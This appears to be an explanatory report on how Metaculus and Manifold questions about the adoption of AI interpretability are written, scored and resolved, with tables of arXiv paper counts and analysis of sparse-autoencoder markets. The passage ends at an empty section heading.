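# Forecasting-platform questions on the adoption of interpretability, and how they resolved

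## How do forecasting platforms settle a question, and what would count as adopting interpretability?

Forecasting platforms are websites where people put probabilities on future events and later learn how accurate they were. Two of the best known are Metaculus, which combines its users' probability estimates, and Manifold, a prediction market where users bet with play money. Since 2020, forecasters on these and similar sites have tried to predict how interpretability will fare. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains or alters a model's behaviour by working on its internals, not only its inputs and outputs.

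Few questions on forecasting platforms ask directly about interpretability in models that serve real users. Most use a proxy for adoption that is easier to check, such as a count of papers, a win over a simpler method, or a release by a lab. How informative a yes or no resolution is therefore depends on who resolved the question, under what rules, and what the question's author meant by "adoption".

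### Metaculus: review first, then administrators decide

Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide its outcome. To resolve a question is to declare that outcome.

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, volunteer moderators elected by the community then approve it or return it with requests for changes, usually within a week or two. Under the guidelines, a question should have criteria that leave little room for discretion, an authoritative source, and a fallback in case that source stops publishing. The guidelines also include a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. One example that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because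 it is unclear how to define such a goal or distinguish it from other kinds.

Moderators also reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they think it important enough to deserve the effort. A separate Metaculus checklist warns against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, since people under pressure soften what they say. It also warns against a headline that overstates or understates the criteria. Both warnings apply to interpretability, where a lab can use or avoid the words "understood" and "interpretable" as it likes.

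Once a question opens, forecasters enter probabilities and can revise them until it closes. Metaculus publishes a median of these forecasts, called the Community Prediction, which gives recent ones more weight. It hides this median at first so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones.

The scoring rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred gets a Baseline score of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), so a forecast of 50% scores 0 either way. In the worked example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. If they exaggerated to 90%, the two scores would be +85 and −232, and their expected score would fall to about +21. A second measure, the Peer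 score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question.

Both scores are averages over the whole period the question was scheduled to stay open. If the event happens early, the remaining days count as zeros, so a forecaster can be right and still earn few points.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question, and the site's competition rules leave the final decision to the company's sole discretion. In practice, Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow their text. It normally disregards the background section. Administrators may clarify a question while it is open, and are most willing to do so when it is new or when the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning. They can also change a resolution if they find they made a mistake. For a few exceptionally important questions, the criteria name a Resolution Council,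 a person or group with authority to decide.

Metaculus can resolve a question with an answer (yes, no, a number or a date) or cancel it in one of two ways. An *ambiguous* resolution means that the facts are unclear, perhaps because reports conflict or a data source has vanished. Administrators *annul* a question when the facts are clear but the question does not specify how to resolve it in that case, or when events have made one of its assumptions false. They may also annul a question that could not realistically resolve as no, since forecasters would otherwise gain by predicting yes regardless of the truth. Neither outcome produces scores. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023. Before then, "ambiguous" covered both situations, so the label on an older question does not show whether the facts were unclear or the question was flawed.

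### Manifold: the author is the judge

When James Grugett and his cofounders introduced Manifold, they said it differed from existing markets in two ways: anyone could create a market, and its creator would decide how it resolved. No moderator has to approve the wording first.

Manifold users start with 1,000 mana (written M), a play currency they cannot convert to cash. The site also offered a form of real-money betting, "sweepcash", which ended on 28 March 2025, according to a Manifold market about the site's growth. In a yes-or-no market, a YES share pays M1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. At a price of 30%, a share costs about M0.30, and each purchase pushes the price up. When no other user has offered a matching trade, an automated market maker takes the other side. A bet moves the price further in a market that holds little mana, so one confident person can shift the "probability"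 there a long way.

On Manifold, a market's creator picks the outcome and is explicitly allowed to use their own judgment. If the market resolves to yes or no, each matching share pays M1. A creator who thinks the truth lies in between can resolve to a percentage, and each YES share then pays that fraction of M1. For example, if a market resolves to 50%, 300 YES shares return M150, which is a profit for a trader who bought them at 10% and a loss for one who bought them at 90%.

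Resolving a market N/A cancels it. Traders get their stakes back, and Manifold takes back any profit made by selling early. Suppose a trader buys shares for M30, sells them for M70 and spends the gain. If the market later resolves N/A, Manifold deducts M40 from the trader's account, which can push the balance below zero.

Many users dislike this outcome. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev argues that cancelling throws away the work of people who got the price right and lets creators cheat. For example, the creator of a market on aliens arriving by Christmas could bet heavily on yes and collect if they came. If they did not, the creator could start a debate about what "aliens" meant and then propose a refund as the fair compromise. Dreev thinks resolving to a percentage is often better, but accepts N/A where the criteria specified it in advance or where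 an error has made every other outcome unfair. Another user, Eliza, defends specifying N/A in advance as a way to keep an unlikely side event from distorting the price of the event the creator cares about.

Manifold's rules are now closer to dreev's position. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market by resolving it N/A, and Manifold tells creators not to count on this. Under an older version of its FAQ, creators could cancel their own markets, and Manifold promised to try not to punish them for it. A market from that period may therefore have been cancelled only because its creator chose to.

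Moderators have fairly limited power to overrule a market's creator. Under the Manifold rules for moderators, they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong on the criteria. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but must leave the resolution alone. They can step in more freely when a creator is inactive, which the rules define as two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market. If the answer is obvious, a moderator may resolve the market. If it is unclear and the creator cannot be reached, three moderators must all agree on a reading; otherwise the market resolves to N/A.

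Manifold also expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets (*Guidance for running a market*). Creators usually post clarifications in the comments, where later traders can easily miss them, so Manifold built a tool that turns these comments into dated notes in the market's description, each labelled as an AI summary. In *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* (2025), a trader asked the creator, FranklinBaldo, whether comments made after the market closed would count. FranklinBaldo said no, and the tool added a note to that effect, dated 14 February 2025, to the description. The market resolved to 50%, after a puzzled exchange about what a percentage would pay. The tool was still running a year later, when it added a note dated 19 February 2026 to a market on Manifold's next change of direction.

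These notes make an old market harder to interpret. Someone who bet in January may have relied on different terms from someone who bet in March, and the later terms are an AI paraphrase of what the creator wrote. AI can also make the original description unclear. In a Manifold thread about AI-drafted descriptions, one user complained that they are often contradictory and that creators then make "corrections" in the comments that move the odds sharply.

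A market's creator may resolve it before anyone knows the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* that he could close a market early if it was trading above 95% or below 5%, he agreed with the price, and too little uncertainty remained to keep it interesting. Under such a rule, a recorded "no" may mean only that the event looked very unlikely.

*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously despite the review, and that the long criteria make questions slower to write and harder to read. A badly worded question tends to end without a score on Metaculus, but on Manifold it is more often resolved according to one person's reading.

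### The methods in question

A neural network processes an input through many layers of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers spend much of their time studying the numbers these layers compute, which are called *activations*. Four of their tools and ideas recur in the forecasting questions.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. For example, they might run a thousand requests for help with fraud and a thousand ordinary banking questions through a model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe can then flag new requests for help with fraud without changing the model.

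*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. For instance, a researcher could average the activations for formal letters, subtract the average for casual messages, and add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. If the method works, the model's prose becomes more formal without retraining.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that a person can understand each feature. If a feature is active mainly on passages about bridges, a researcher may label it "bridges", but the label is a guess, and the feature may also respond to things the researcher never looked at.

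A *circuit* is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task might contain one part that detects that "John" occurs twice, another that suppresses the repeated name, and a third that copies the remaining name into the answer.

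Each of these competes with methods that don't use the model's internals. The *baseline* is the simpler or standard method that a new one must beat to count as useful. For the fraud probe, it could be a classifier that reads only the text of the request.

### Five things "adoption" can mean

Everyday words can make a forecasting question hard to settle. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear how to settle the bet because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" all needed definitions, and the matter went to an arbiter. The phrase "use interpretability" is at least as vague as those terms.

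Suppose a platform asks, "Will labs use interpretability by 2027?", and a lab publishes a paper on the fraud probe during 2026. In the lab's own comparison, an ordinary text classifier catches more fraud than the probe. The safety team still runs the probe on the next model as one of its checks before release. The finished product relies on the text classifier, and nobody sells the probe or anything built on it.

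| What "use" means | What would have to happen | Answer for this lab |
|---|---|---|
| A published result | Researchers report that the method works on some model | Yes |
| A win over a baseline | The method beats the simpler alternative in a fair comparison | No |
| Testing before release | Staff apply it to a model that the lab is about to release | Yes |
| A running product | It operates while the model serves real users | No |
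| Commercial sale | Customers pay for the method or a tool based on it | No |

A yes on one row is only weak evidence about the others, because the five meanings are not successive stages. This lab tested its model with a method that had performed worse than its baseline, and a startup could sell a tool that no one had compared with anything.

They also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Papers and price lists are public, but outsiders usually learn what a lab runs in testing or inside a product only if the lab discloses it. If the lab says nothing, they can't tell whether the answer is no or the lab prefers not to say. A Metaculus question about private use therefore risks resolving as ambiguous, or being one where only a yes could ever be confirmed. Since an administrator has about 15 minutes to spend on a question, a question writer has good reason to ask about papers instead.

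Other parts of the invented sentence are also ambiguous. "Labs" could mean one lab or all the large ones, and "by 2027" could mean by the end of 2026 or by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a call for entries from November 2026, shows the usual fix. It recommends asking where 2027 will rank in a particular NASA temperature series rather than whether the year will be "especially hot". No comparable series exists for the use of interpretability inside AI companies.

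The invented question could be published on Manifold as written. Its creator might resolve it yes because of the safety team's check, or no because the probe never reached the product. A creator who counted two of the five meanings as met could also resolve it to 40%. Moderators would have no grounds to change any of these resolutions, since each rests on a defensible reading.

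## What have forecasters been asked about interpretability?

A search of Metaculus and Manifold found 21 questions about interpretability. They are about how many papers researchers will publish, whether one method beats another, what a lab will release, how well anyone understands a model, or how much money a company will make. None is about whether a deployed system (a model that serves real users) relies on interpretability.

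All five Metaculus questions are about counts of papers on the preprint server arXiv. *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covers six months, and four sister questions cover one, two, six and ten years.

Manifold's closest equivalent is *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field in which researchers try to work out in detail what a network computes. The researcher Neel Nanda published the list of problems in December 2022. A companion market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, is about which kinds of problem would make up the total.

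The Manifold user Mira created two markets about OpenAI: *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable* and *Will OpenAI release a technical report on a model*. The report in the second market would have to include interpretability benchmarks. Both markets arose from the comments on *Will OpenAI give alignment researchers access to a model that is useful*, which does not mention interpretability and is not among the 21.

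Several markets are about understanding AI models. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, asks whether anyone will find, inside a language model, a kind of pattern that was unknown to AI and cognitive science in 2006. *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is about one small model from 2019, and *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* is about working parts that researchers could extract, such as a sorting routine. *AI honesty #3* is about tools for detecting deception, and *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* is about income from mechanistic interpretability in 2028.

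The remaining questions are three small markets, described in full below, and four that appear only as links beside one of them. Dashes in the table mark details missing from the stored copies.

| What it measures | Question | Platform and creator | Opened | People | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | Papers, Dec 2020 to June 2021 | Metaculus | 2020 | 84 | Resolved: 260 |
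| Research output | Papers, Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | Metaculus | 2021 | 39 | Resolved: 560 |
| Research output | Papers, Feb 2021 to Feb 2023 | Metaculus | 2021 | 31 | Resolved: 1,211 |
| Research output | Papers, 2021 through 2026 | Metaculus | 2020 | 79 | Due 31 Dec 2026; 7,121 when forecasting closed in Feb 2025 |
| Research output | Papers, Feb 2021 to Feb 2031 | Metaculus | 2021 | 51 | Pending; about 14,500 when forecasting closed in April 2025 |
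| Research output | Share of 200 open problems solved by 2025 | Manifold | 2023 | 8 | Resolved: 14% |
| Research output | Categories of the solved problems | Manifold | – | 6 | No outcome found; "circuits in the wild" led at 27% (copy dated Feb 2026) |
| Win over a baseline | Anthropic's SAE training gives equally interpretable features | Manifold, Arthur Conmy | 2024 | 2 | No outcome found; 50% (Sept 2024) |
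| Win over a baseline | Gated SAEs better than Anthropic's training | Manifold | – | – | No outcome found; 63% (Sept 2024) |
| Win over a baseline | The two SAE methods work better together | Manifold | – | – | No outcome found; 64% (Sept 2024) |
| Lab release | OpenAI shares weights of an interpretable model by end of 2024 | Manifold, Mira | 2023 | 84 | Resolved: no |
| Lab release | OpenAI reports on an alignment research model by end of 2024 | Manifold, Mira | 2023 | 75 | Resolved: no |
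| Lab release | Anthropic publishes its SAE training code | Manifold | – | – | No outcome or price found |
| Lab practice | A model costing over $30M trained to be more interpretable by end of 2027 | Manifold | – | – | Open; 57% (Sept 2024) |
| Understanding | Superposition is true | Manifold | – | 8 | No outcome found; 46% (Dec 2025) |
| Understanding | A pattern unfamiliar in 2006 found in a language model by end of 2026 | Manifold, Eliezer Yudkowsky | – | 789 | Open; 26% (May 2026) |
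| Understanding | Percentage of GPT-2 "solved" | Manifold, Ihor Kendiukhov | – | 8 | Open; 33% (April 2026) |
| Understanding | Distinct algorithms identified in language models by 2028 | Manifold | – | – | Open; no price found |
| Detecting deception | Interpretability tools for this by 2027 | Manifold | by 2023 | 17 | Open; 48% (2025) |
| Other sciences | Interpretability commonplace in physics papers by end of 2025 | Manifold | – | 25 | No outcome found; 10% (July 2025) |
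| Revenue | Largest company revenue in 2028 | Manifold | – | 16 | Open; $10M–$100M led at 34% (copy dated Sept 2025) |
| Use in products | None found | – | – | – | – |

### Few answers and few traders

Only six of the 21 questions in the table have a known outcome. Four resolved to a number, and two, both about OpenAI, resolved no. Two yes-or-no results are weak evidence about interpretability's progress. Eight questions are still pending, four should have closed by now but have no recorded outcome, and three are known only by their titles.

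The creators of all 16 Manifold markets have the final say on how the markets resolve, but some require much more judgement than others. The creator of the market on open problems resolved it by counting entries in two online tables. Yudkowsky's market depends on what he considers unfamiliar to the science of 2006. The creator of the revenue market promises a "best estimate" and will decide subjectively which work counts as mechanistic interpretability.

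The split between the two platforms is what one would expect from their rules. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus than Manifold, which has an "anything goes" attitude. It words many of them for a resolution council to decide. The Metaculus questions in the table can be resolved without a council's judgement, but they don't cover whether a method works.

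The trading is thin. Trader numbers are available for 11 of the Manifold markets, and the median is 16. Yudkowsky's market has 789 traders, over three times as many as the other ten combined. In seven of the 11, the total amount traded was less than a new user's starting balance, so probabilities such as 33% for GPT-2 or 46% for superposition should not be read as the view of a large group.

The revenue market comes closest to covering deployed systems. Its creator gives examples of what would count, such as consultants earning income by using interpretability to show an insurance regulator that a model does not discriminate by race, or an AI lab earning more because interpretability helped it specify what people want. The second example could involve a product with millions of users, but the market would count only the revenue. The question about a $30 million model concerns how a lab trains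 it, and its title doesn't require anyone to release the model.

### What the search could have missed

The search did not cover the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and INFER or the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi, which may have questions about deployed systems. Metaculus and Manifold could also have some that don't use the word "interpretability", since a question about a "safety monitor" or a "lie detector" might involve a probe. The table also omits bets that turned up only in discussions elsewhere, such as one Neel Nanda posted on whether sparse autoencoders would be used successfully on a practical task.

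Manifold's live pages did not load, so the Manifold prices come from stored copies. A market listed without an outcome may have resolved after its last copy was saved.

A copy's contents can be older than its date suggests. The copy of the companion market on open problems is dated February 2026, but it shows the market still open more than a year after it was due to resolve. The September 2025 copy of the revenue market still offers new users sweepcash, which Manifold dropped in March 2025, so the prices it shows probably predate that change.

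### Conmy's market on sparse autoencoders

Researchers training a sparse autoencoder use a penalty to keep few features active, which makes the network rebuild the activations somewhat less accurately. In April 2024, Anthropic said it had changed its training method to use a new form of the penalty, phase the penalty in gradually, and start with matching weights in the half of the network that finds features and the half that rebuilds the activations.

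Arthur Conmy and his colleagues had just proposed a rival design, the gated SAE. For the same amount of training computation, it could rebuild activations as accurately as a standard SAE with fewer active features. That does not show whether a person would find the features easier to understand, and interpretability was what Conmy asked about in Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*

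The market would resolve yes if Anthropic's techniques gave "equally interpretable features" at a majority of the places tested inside any one of the openly available models Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Anyone could run the study, using the method from the gated SAE paper. Conmy asked for results significant at *p* = 0.1, because his team had found the usual 0.05 hard to reach without many samples.

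That threshold fits the question badly because a *p*-value normally tests for a difference. It is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if no real gap exists. A significant result would suggest that the features were *not* equally interpretable, while an insignificant one might only mean that the study was too small. To show equality, Conmy would have needed to set the largest gap he would tolerate, such as five percentage points in the share of features people could explain, and check whether the data ruled out anything larger.

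The title also leaves out what the features should be as interpretable *as*. Conmy seems to have meant gated SAEs, since the two linked markets are about them. The market resolves yes if anyone "ever" gets the required result, but the criteria don't define what would count as a no.

By September 2024 the market had two traders, M20 in trades and a price of 50%. Conmy had said he would place an initial bet and then stay out, so he may have been one of the two. No resolution has turned up, nor any sign that anyone ran the study.

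### A poll on whether superposition is true

A second market, Manifold's *Is superposition true?*, was meant to directly test an assumption behind sparse autoencoders. It defines the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a model's activations are a compressed representation of sparse, interpretable features, with a linear map from the features to the activations.

Let *x* be a list of *n* activations and *f* a longer list of *m* features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. The hypothesis is that *x* = *Wf*, where *W* is a fixed table of numbers. Each feature then has its own direction in activation space, and the model adds the directions of the active features. It can represent more features than it has activations because few are active at once. For example, with two activations, three features could point 120 degrees apart, and an observer could tell which one was active if the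 other two were not.

The creator planned to resolve the market by poll but listed some signs for voters to consider. Frequent, successful use of the hypothesis to understand GPT-like models would favour yes, as would the lack of a clear example of a useful, interpretable feature that needs a more complex encoding. Researchers abandoning the approach or finding interpretable non-linear features would favour no.

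These signs can conflict. Researchers might get good results from the hypothesis for years while knowing of several exceptions. They could also abandon it for reasons unrelated to its truth, for instance because it was correct but not useful.

Voters could disagree even about a possible counterexample. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), by Bhalla and eleven co-authors, suggests that future methods should treat geometric objects, not only individual directions, as the basic units of interpretability. The days of the week, for instance, might form a circle. One voter could call that a non-linear feature and vote no, while another could vote yes because a circle fits in a plane, which two directions added together can describe.

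The criteria do not specify who could vote in the poll or when, and the creator asked for suggestions to improve them. A copy from December 2025 shows eight traders, a price of 46% and a closing date of 31 December. I have found neither the poll nor a resolution.

### Four physics papers in five

The third market, Manifold's *Will interpretability be commonplace in physics papers relying on machine learning*, is about scientists' own use of machine learning. Its premise is that most physics papers get away with "black box" methods, and the question was whether this would "radically change" by the end of 2025.

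The question would resolve yes only if at least 80% of the relevant arXiv papers in physics and astronomy qualified during at least one month. A paper was relevant if its title or abstract included "machine learning" or a suitable equivalent. It could qualify by using an inherently interpretable method or by devoting at least a paragraph and a figure to explainability. In the comments, the creator said that papers applying physics to machine learning, such as studies of phase transitions in neural networks, would not count toward the qualifying papers or the total.

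This is the most precise of the three markets, but a yes would have been weak evidence about interpretability as a way of studying a model's internals. A paper that used a simple formula would qualify without any extra effort. A paper that explained a neural network by changing its inputs and watching its outputs would also qualify, even if the explanation was wrong.

Sampling error could also produce a yes even if the true share never reached 80%, because a single month at that level is enough. The creator planned to read a representative sample if there were too many papers to check by hand. Suppose the true share were 70% every month and the creator sampled 30 papers each time. By luck alone, at least 24 of the 30 (80%) would qualify in about 16% of months, and the chance of at least one such month in a year would be 1 − 0.84¹², or about 88%.

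Traders did not expect the share to get that high. The price was 10% in a copy of the market from March 2025 and still 10% in July, after the market had gained one trader and M1 in trades. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025), by Rowan and a co-author, treats interpretability as a common goal in the field, but that is a much weaker standard than four papers in five. No outcome for this market has turned up, nor has a sample of papers that could settle it.

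## Why did the questions that counted papers resolve cleanly, and what did they measure?

The market on physics papers required someone to read papers and judge whether each one qualified, while Metaculus's five questions required only a count of arXiv papers on AI safety, interpretability or explainability. A search of a public archive was enough to settle the three that have resolved. Nobody had to decide whether a method worked or whether a lab had adopted it, which made the questions easy to resolve but also makes the counts poor evidence of adoption.

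### The tournament behind the questions

The questions belong to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a tournament with $50,000 in prizes that opened in December 2020. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from AI, commissioned the forecasts and recommended a $121,124 contract for a second forecasting company, Hypermind, to collaborate on the project. The organisers wanted to study how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead, so the series repeats one question over five periods, from six months to ten years.

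According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, questions running past about mid-February 2022 did not affect the prizes, which rules out the three longest of these. Participants still had to answer every question in a round to qualify, so they had a reason to enter some forecast for 2031, but no financial reason to think hard about it. Metaculus told them that the long questions might nevertheless be the most important.

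### Every forecast was too high

The table compares the three results with four other paper counts from the same tournament. The middle half is the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the combined forecast. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about half of all results should fall within that range.

| Papers on | Period | Result | Median forecast | Middle half | Forecast too high by |
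|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | Dec 2020 to June 2021 | 260 | 287 | 239–338 | 10% |
| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | 560 | 583 | 497–689 | 4% |
| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | Feb 2021 to Feb 2023 | 1,211 | 1,464 | 1,184–1,763 | 21% |
| Computation and language | Dec 2020 to June 2021 | 3,938 | 4,391 | 3,943–4,892 | 12% |
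| Few-shot learning | Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | 1,671 | 1,787 | 1,579–1,978 | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | about 3,380 | 4,031 | 3,805–4,269 | 19% |
| Natural language processing | Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | 8,066 | 9,585 | – | 19% |

All three interpretability results fell within the middle half of the forecast, though the two-year count was only 27 papers above the bottom of that range. The count for computation and language was outside its range by five papers.

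The quality of a forecast depends on its spread as well as the percentage error of its median. The median for reinforcement learning was 19% too high, slightly better than the 21% error on the two-year interpretability question. But Metaculus (2021) gave the reinforcement learning forecast a Baseline score of −3.2, slightly worse than if the probability had been spread evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus scored the two-year interpretability forecast at 81.4. The reinforcement learning forecasters had put half their probability within about 6% of their median, while the interpretability forecasters had put half of theirs within about 20%.

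All seven forecasts were too high, but the misses weren't independent. The questions covered overlapping periods and drew on much the same group of people, so a single mistake about how fast arXiv was growing could have caused all seven overestimates. If the misses had been independent, and each forecast equally likely to miss in either direction, the chance of seven overestimates would have been 1 in 128.

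*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023, Open Philanthropy) reviewed the 69 of the wider tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, and found the same tendency. Forecasters had overestimated the number of papers and the growth of computing power, and underestimated scores on AI benchmarks. There was no evidence of bias across all the questions together. When forecasts were too high, they were usually far too high, with the result more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, though forecasts in the interpretability series did better.

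These results could mean that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical impact lagged behind. Prieto doubted that paper counts could support this reading, since the number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference schedules than on underlying growth. The distortion looks small for interpretability, since doubling the six-month count of 260 gives 520, 7% below the 560 that Metaculus counted for the year from January 2021.

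### Why a count is easy to settle

An administrator can search arXiv well within the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus wants them to spend on a question. Small counting mistakes also matter little when the question asks for a number. The first result was 260 papers in 182 days, or about 1.4 a day, so including one extra day would have changed it by about half a percent. But a single paper could have changed the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the total would reach 260.

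Even questions that count papers need rules about what to count. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) similarly asked how many AI papers would be posted to arXiv between July and September 2020. It counted a paper as an AI paper if its authors had filed it under any of five arXiv categories, such as computer vision or robotics. Nine days before the period ended, the organisers had to add that a revised paper keeps its original submission date. The final count was 10,808.

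arXiv's numbering can cause a similar problem. A paper's identifier reflects the month when arXiv first announces it, which may not be the month when its authors submitted it, according to the arXiv help page *Availability of submissions*. Two people could count the same papers correctly, one by identifier and one by submission date, and get slightly different totals.

Interpretability has no arXiv category, so Metaculus had to use keywords. The stored copies of the five questions do not include the search terms or the comments. Without the search terms, an outsider cannot repeat the three counts or produce a running total for the question due on 31 December 2026. It is also unclear whether any forecaster disputed a count.

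### What 7,121 papers would imply

That question covers 2021 through 2026. Forecasting closed in February 2025, and Metaculus gives the last estimate as 7,121. The earlier results make it possible to work out how much growth this assumes:

1. At the 2021 rate, about 70 papers would have appeared between 1 January and mid-February 2021. Adding the 1,211 from the next two years gives about 1,280 by mid-February 2023.
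2. This leaves about 5,840 papers for the remaining 3.9 years, or roughly 1,500 a year.
3. The average over the previous two years was about 600 a year, so the rate would have to be two and a half times as high.

The increase could be gradual. If about 560 papers appeared in the first of those two years, about 650 appeared in the second, an increase of 16%. For the total to reach 7,121, the yearly number would then have to grow by about 37% every year, to around 2,300 in 2026. If it grew by only 16% a year, the total would be about 5,000, near the bottom of the middle half of the forecast in early 2025, which Metaculus showed as roughly 4,700 to 10,150.

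The 16% is a weak guide, though, because it comes from a period that ended less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters could revise their predictions on the six-year question for another two years. They had seen interest in language models surge and could reasonably have expected more papers as a result.

The ten-year forecast is harder to reconcile with this. Metaculus estimates about 14,500 papers from February 2021 to February 2031, and an earlier copy gives a middle half of about 8,400 to 23,400. Subtracting the papers expected by the end of 2026 leaves about 7,400 for the last four years and six weeks, or about 1,800 a year. This is below the 2,300 that steady growth would have produced in 2026.

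Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for the tournament in April 2022, describes the same oddity in earlier forecasts. Its author did not believe that safety research would slow down, and suspected that the vocabulary would change until new papers no longer matched the search. (The essay also counts "2021 through 2026" as five years, but it is six.) Another possible explanation is that different groups of people answered the two questions, and nobody had to make the medians agree. Neither question offered a prize, so some of the forecasts may have been quick guesses.

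### What the keywords leave out

The title of the series joins three fields that only partly overlap. A paper that explains a bank's loan decisions by varying the applicant's income and recording how the output changes is about explainability, but does not cover the model's internals. A paper on stopping a robot from knocking over a vase is about AI safety, but may have nothing to do with explanation. Each would add one to the total, as would a study that traces a circuit in a language model, so the total could double without any increase in work on model internals.

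Word choice can also raise or lower the count. A search for "interpretability" would miss a paper on "activation steering" or "sparse autoencoders" if its abstract didn't use that word. Meanwhile, a medical paper might call its model "interpretable" because the model is a short checklist.

Other ways of measuring the field give very different sizes. *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), attributes 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors at US organisations, or 21% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 56,000, or more than 9,000 a year, which is roughly 15 times the Metaculus rate. The counts differ because ETO's definition is evidently much broader and its articles need not be on arXiv. A forecaster who used one count to predict the other would be off by an order of magnitude.

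Citation links are an alternative to keywords for finding papers on a topic. For CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, researchers at Georgetown University looked for groups of papers linked by citations in areas including interpretability. A paper can belong to such a group whatever words it uses. But the researchers had to decide which groups contained enough relevant work, the sort of judgement that a Metaculus administrator doesn't have to make with a keyword search.

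Some research never reaches arXiv. For *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, another tournament essay, BellardiaLemonus searched for safety terms in academic databases and on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The Metaculus essay on timelines says that some safety researchers keep their results private, and that more might do so as they worry about the risks of disclosure.

A count of papers misses private work, which matters especially for measuring adoption. If a lab publishes a paper on a probe for detecting fraud and then abandons the idea, the count rises by one, but it doesn't change if another lab builds a better probe, runs it on every customer conversation and keeps the details secret. Adoption could even lower the count if labs stopped publishing methods that became commercially valuable.

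### Submission limits and papers written with AI

A change in arXiv's rules could also alter the count. Suppose arXiv capped the number of papers each person could submit, starting in October 2026. The cap would barely affect the question due this month, since it would cover only the last three of 72 months. At a rate of 2,300 matching papers a year, arXiv would receive about 575 in those three months. Even if the cap kept out one in ten, the total would fall by fewer than 60, less than 1% of the 7,121 forecast. The cap could matter more for the ten-year question, because it would cover more than four of the ten years if arXiv kept it.

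AI-written papers are a bigger problem for the measure. In 2020, writing a paper took enough work that a count gave a rough idea of how much effort researchers were putting into a field. If AI lets researchers write three papers in the time one used to take, the count triples without anyone new joining the field. Some of the extra papers may contain discoveries, but a keyword search can't separate them from the weak ones.

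AI could also increase submissions across arXiv. If total submissions doubled in two years, they would grow by about 41% a year, slightly more than the 37% needed to reach 7,121. The number of matching papers could then grow as fast as forecast even if the three fields' share of new papers stayed the same. A question about that share would partly avoid this problem and would be nearly as easy to resolve, because arXiv already publishes monthly totals in *Monthly Submissions*.

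## How were the bets on sparse autoencoders judged?

In 2024, some forecasters went beyond counting papers and tried to predict whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations into features, would do a practical job at least as well as the simpler tools engineers already had. One market on this has no recorded outcome, and another resolved "no," which was almost certain from the start. Experiments published in early 2025 are much better evidence of whether SAEs are useful, and most of their results were unfavorable to SAEs.

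### Nanda's missing market

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted a market in 2024 on whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. A downstream task is one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as catching harmful requests.

The market was at 63% when Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, told readers of his blog series to bet on yes. Casper had long criticised interpretability research for producing few practical results, but he thought this was about to change. He praised the market's ground rules and took its existence as a hint that Nanda's team was already working on practical applications.

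Casper said the market was on Metaculus. Metaculus users don't buy shares, so Manifold seems the likelier host, but no page for the market has been found on either site. Its rules, comments and outcome are unknown, and Casper is the only source for the 63%.

### Ten predictions about one paper

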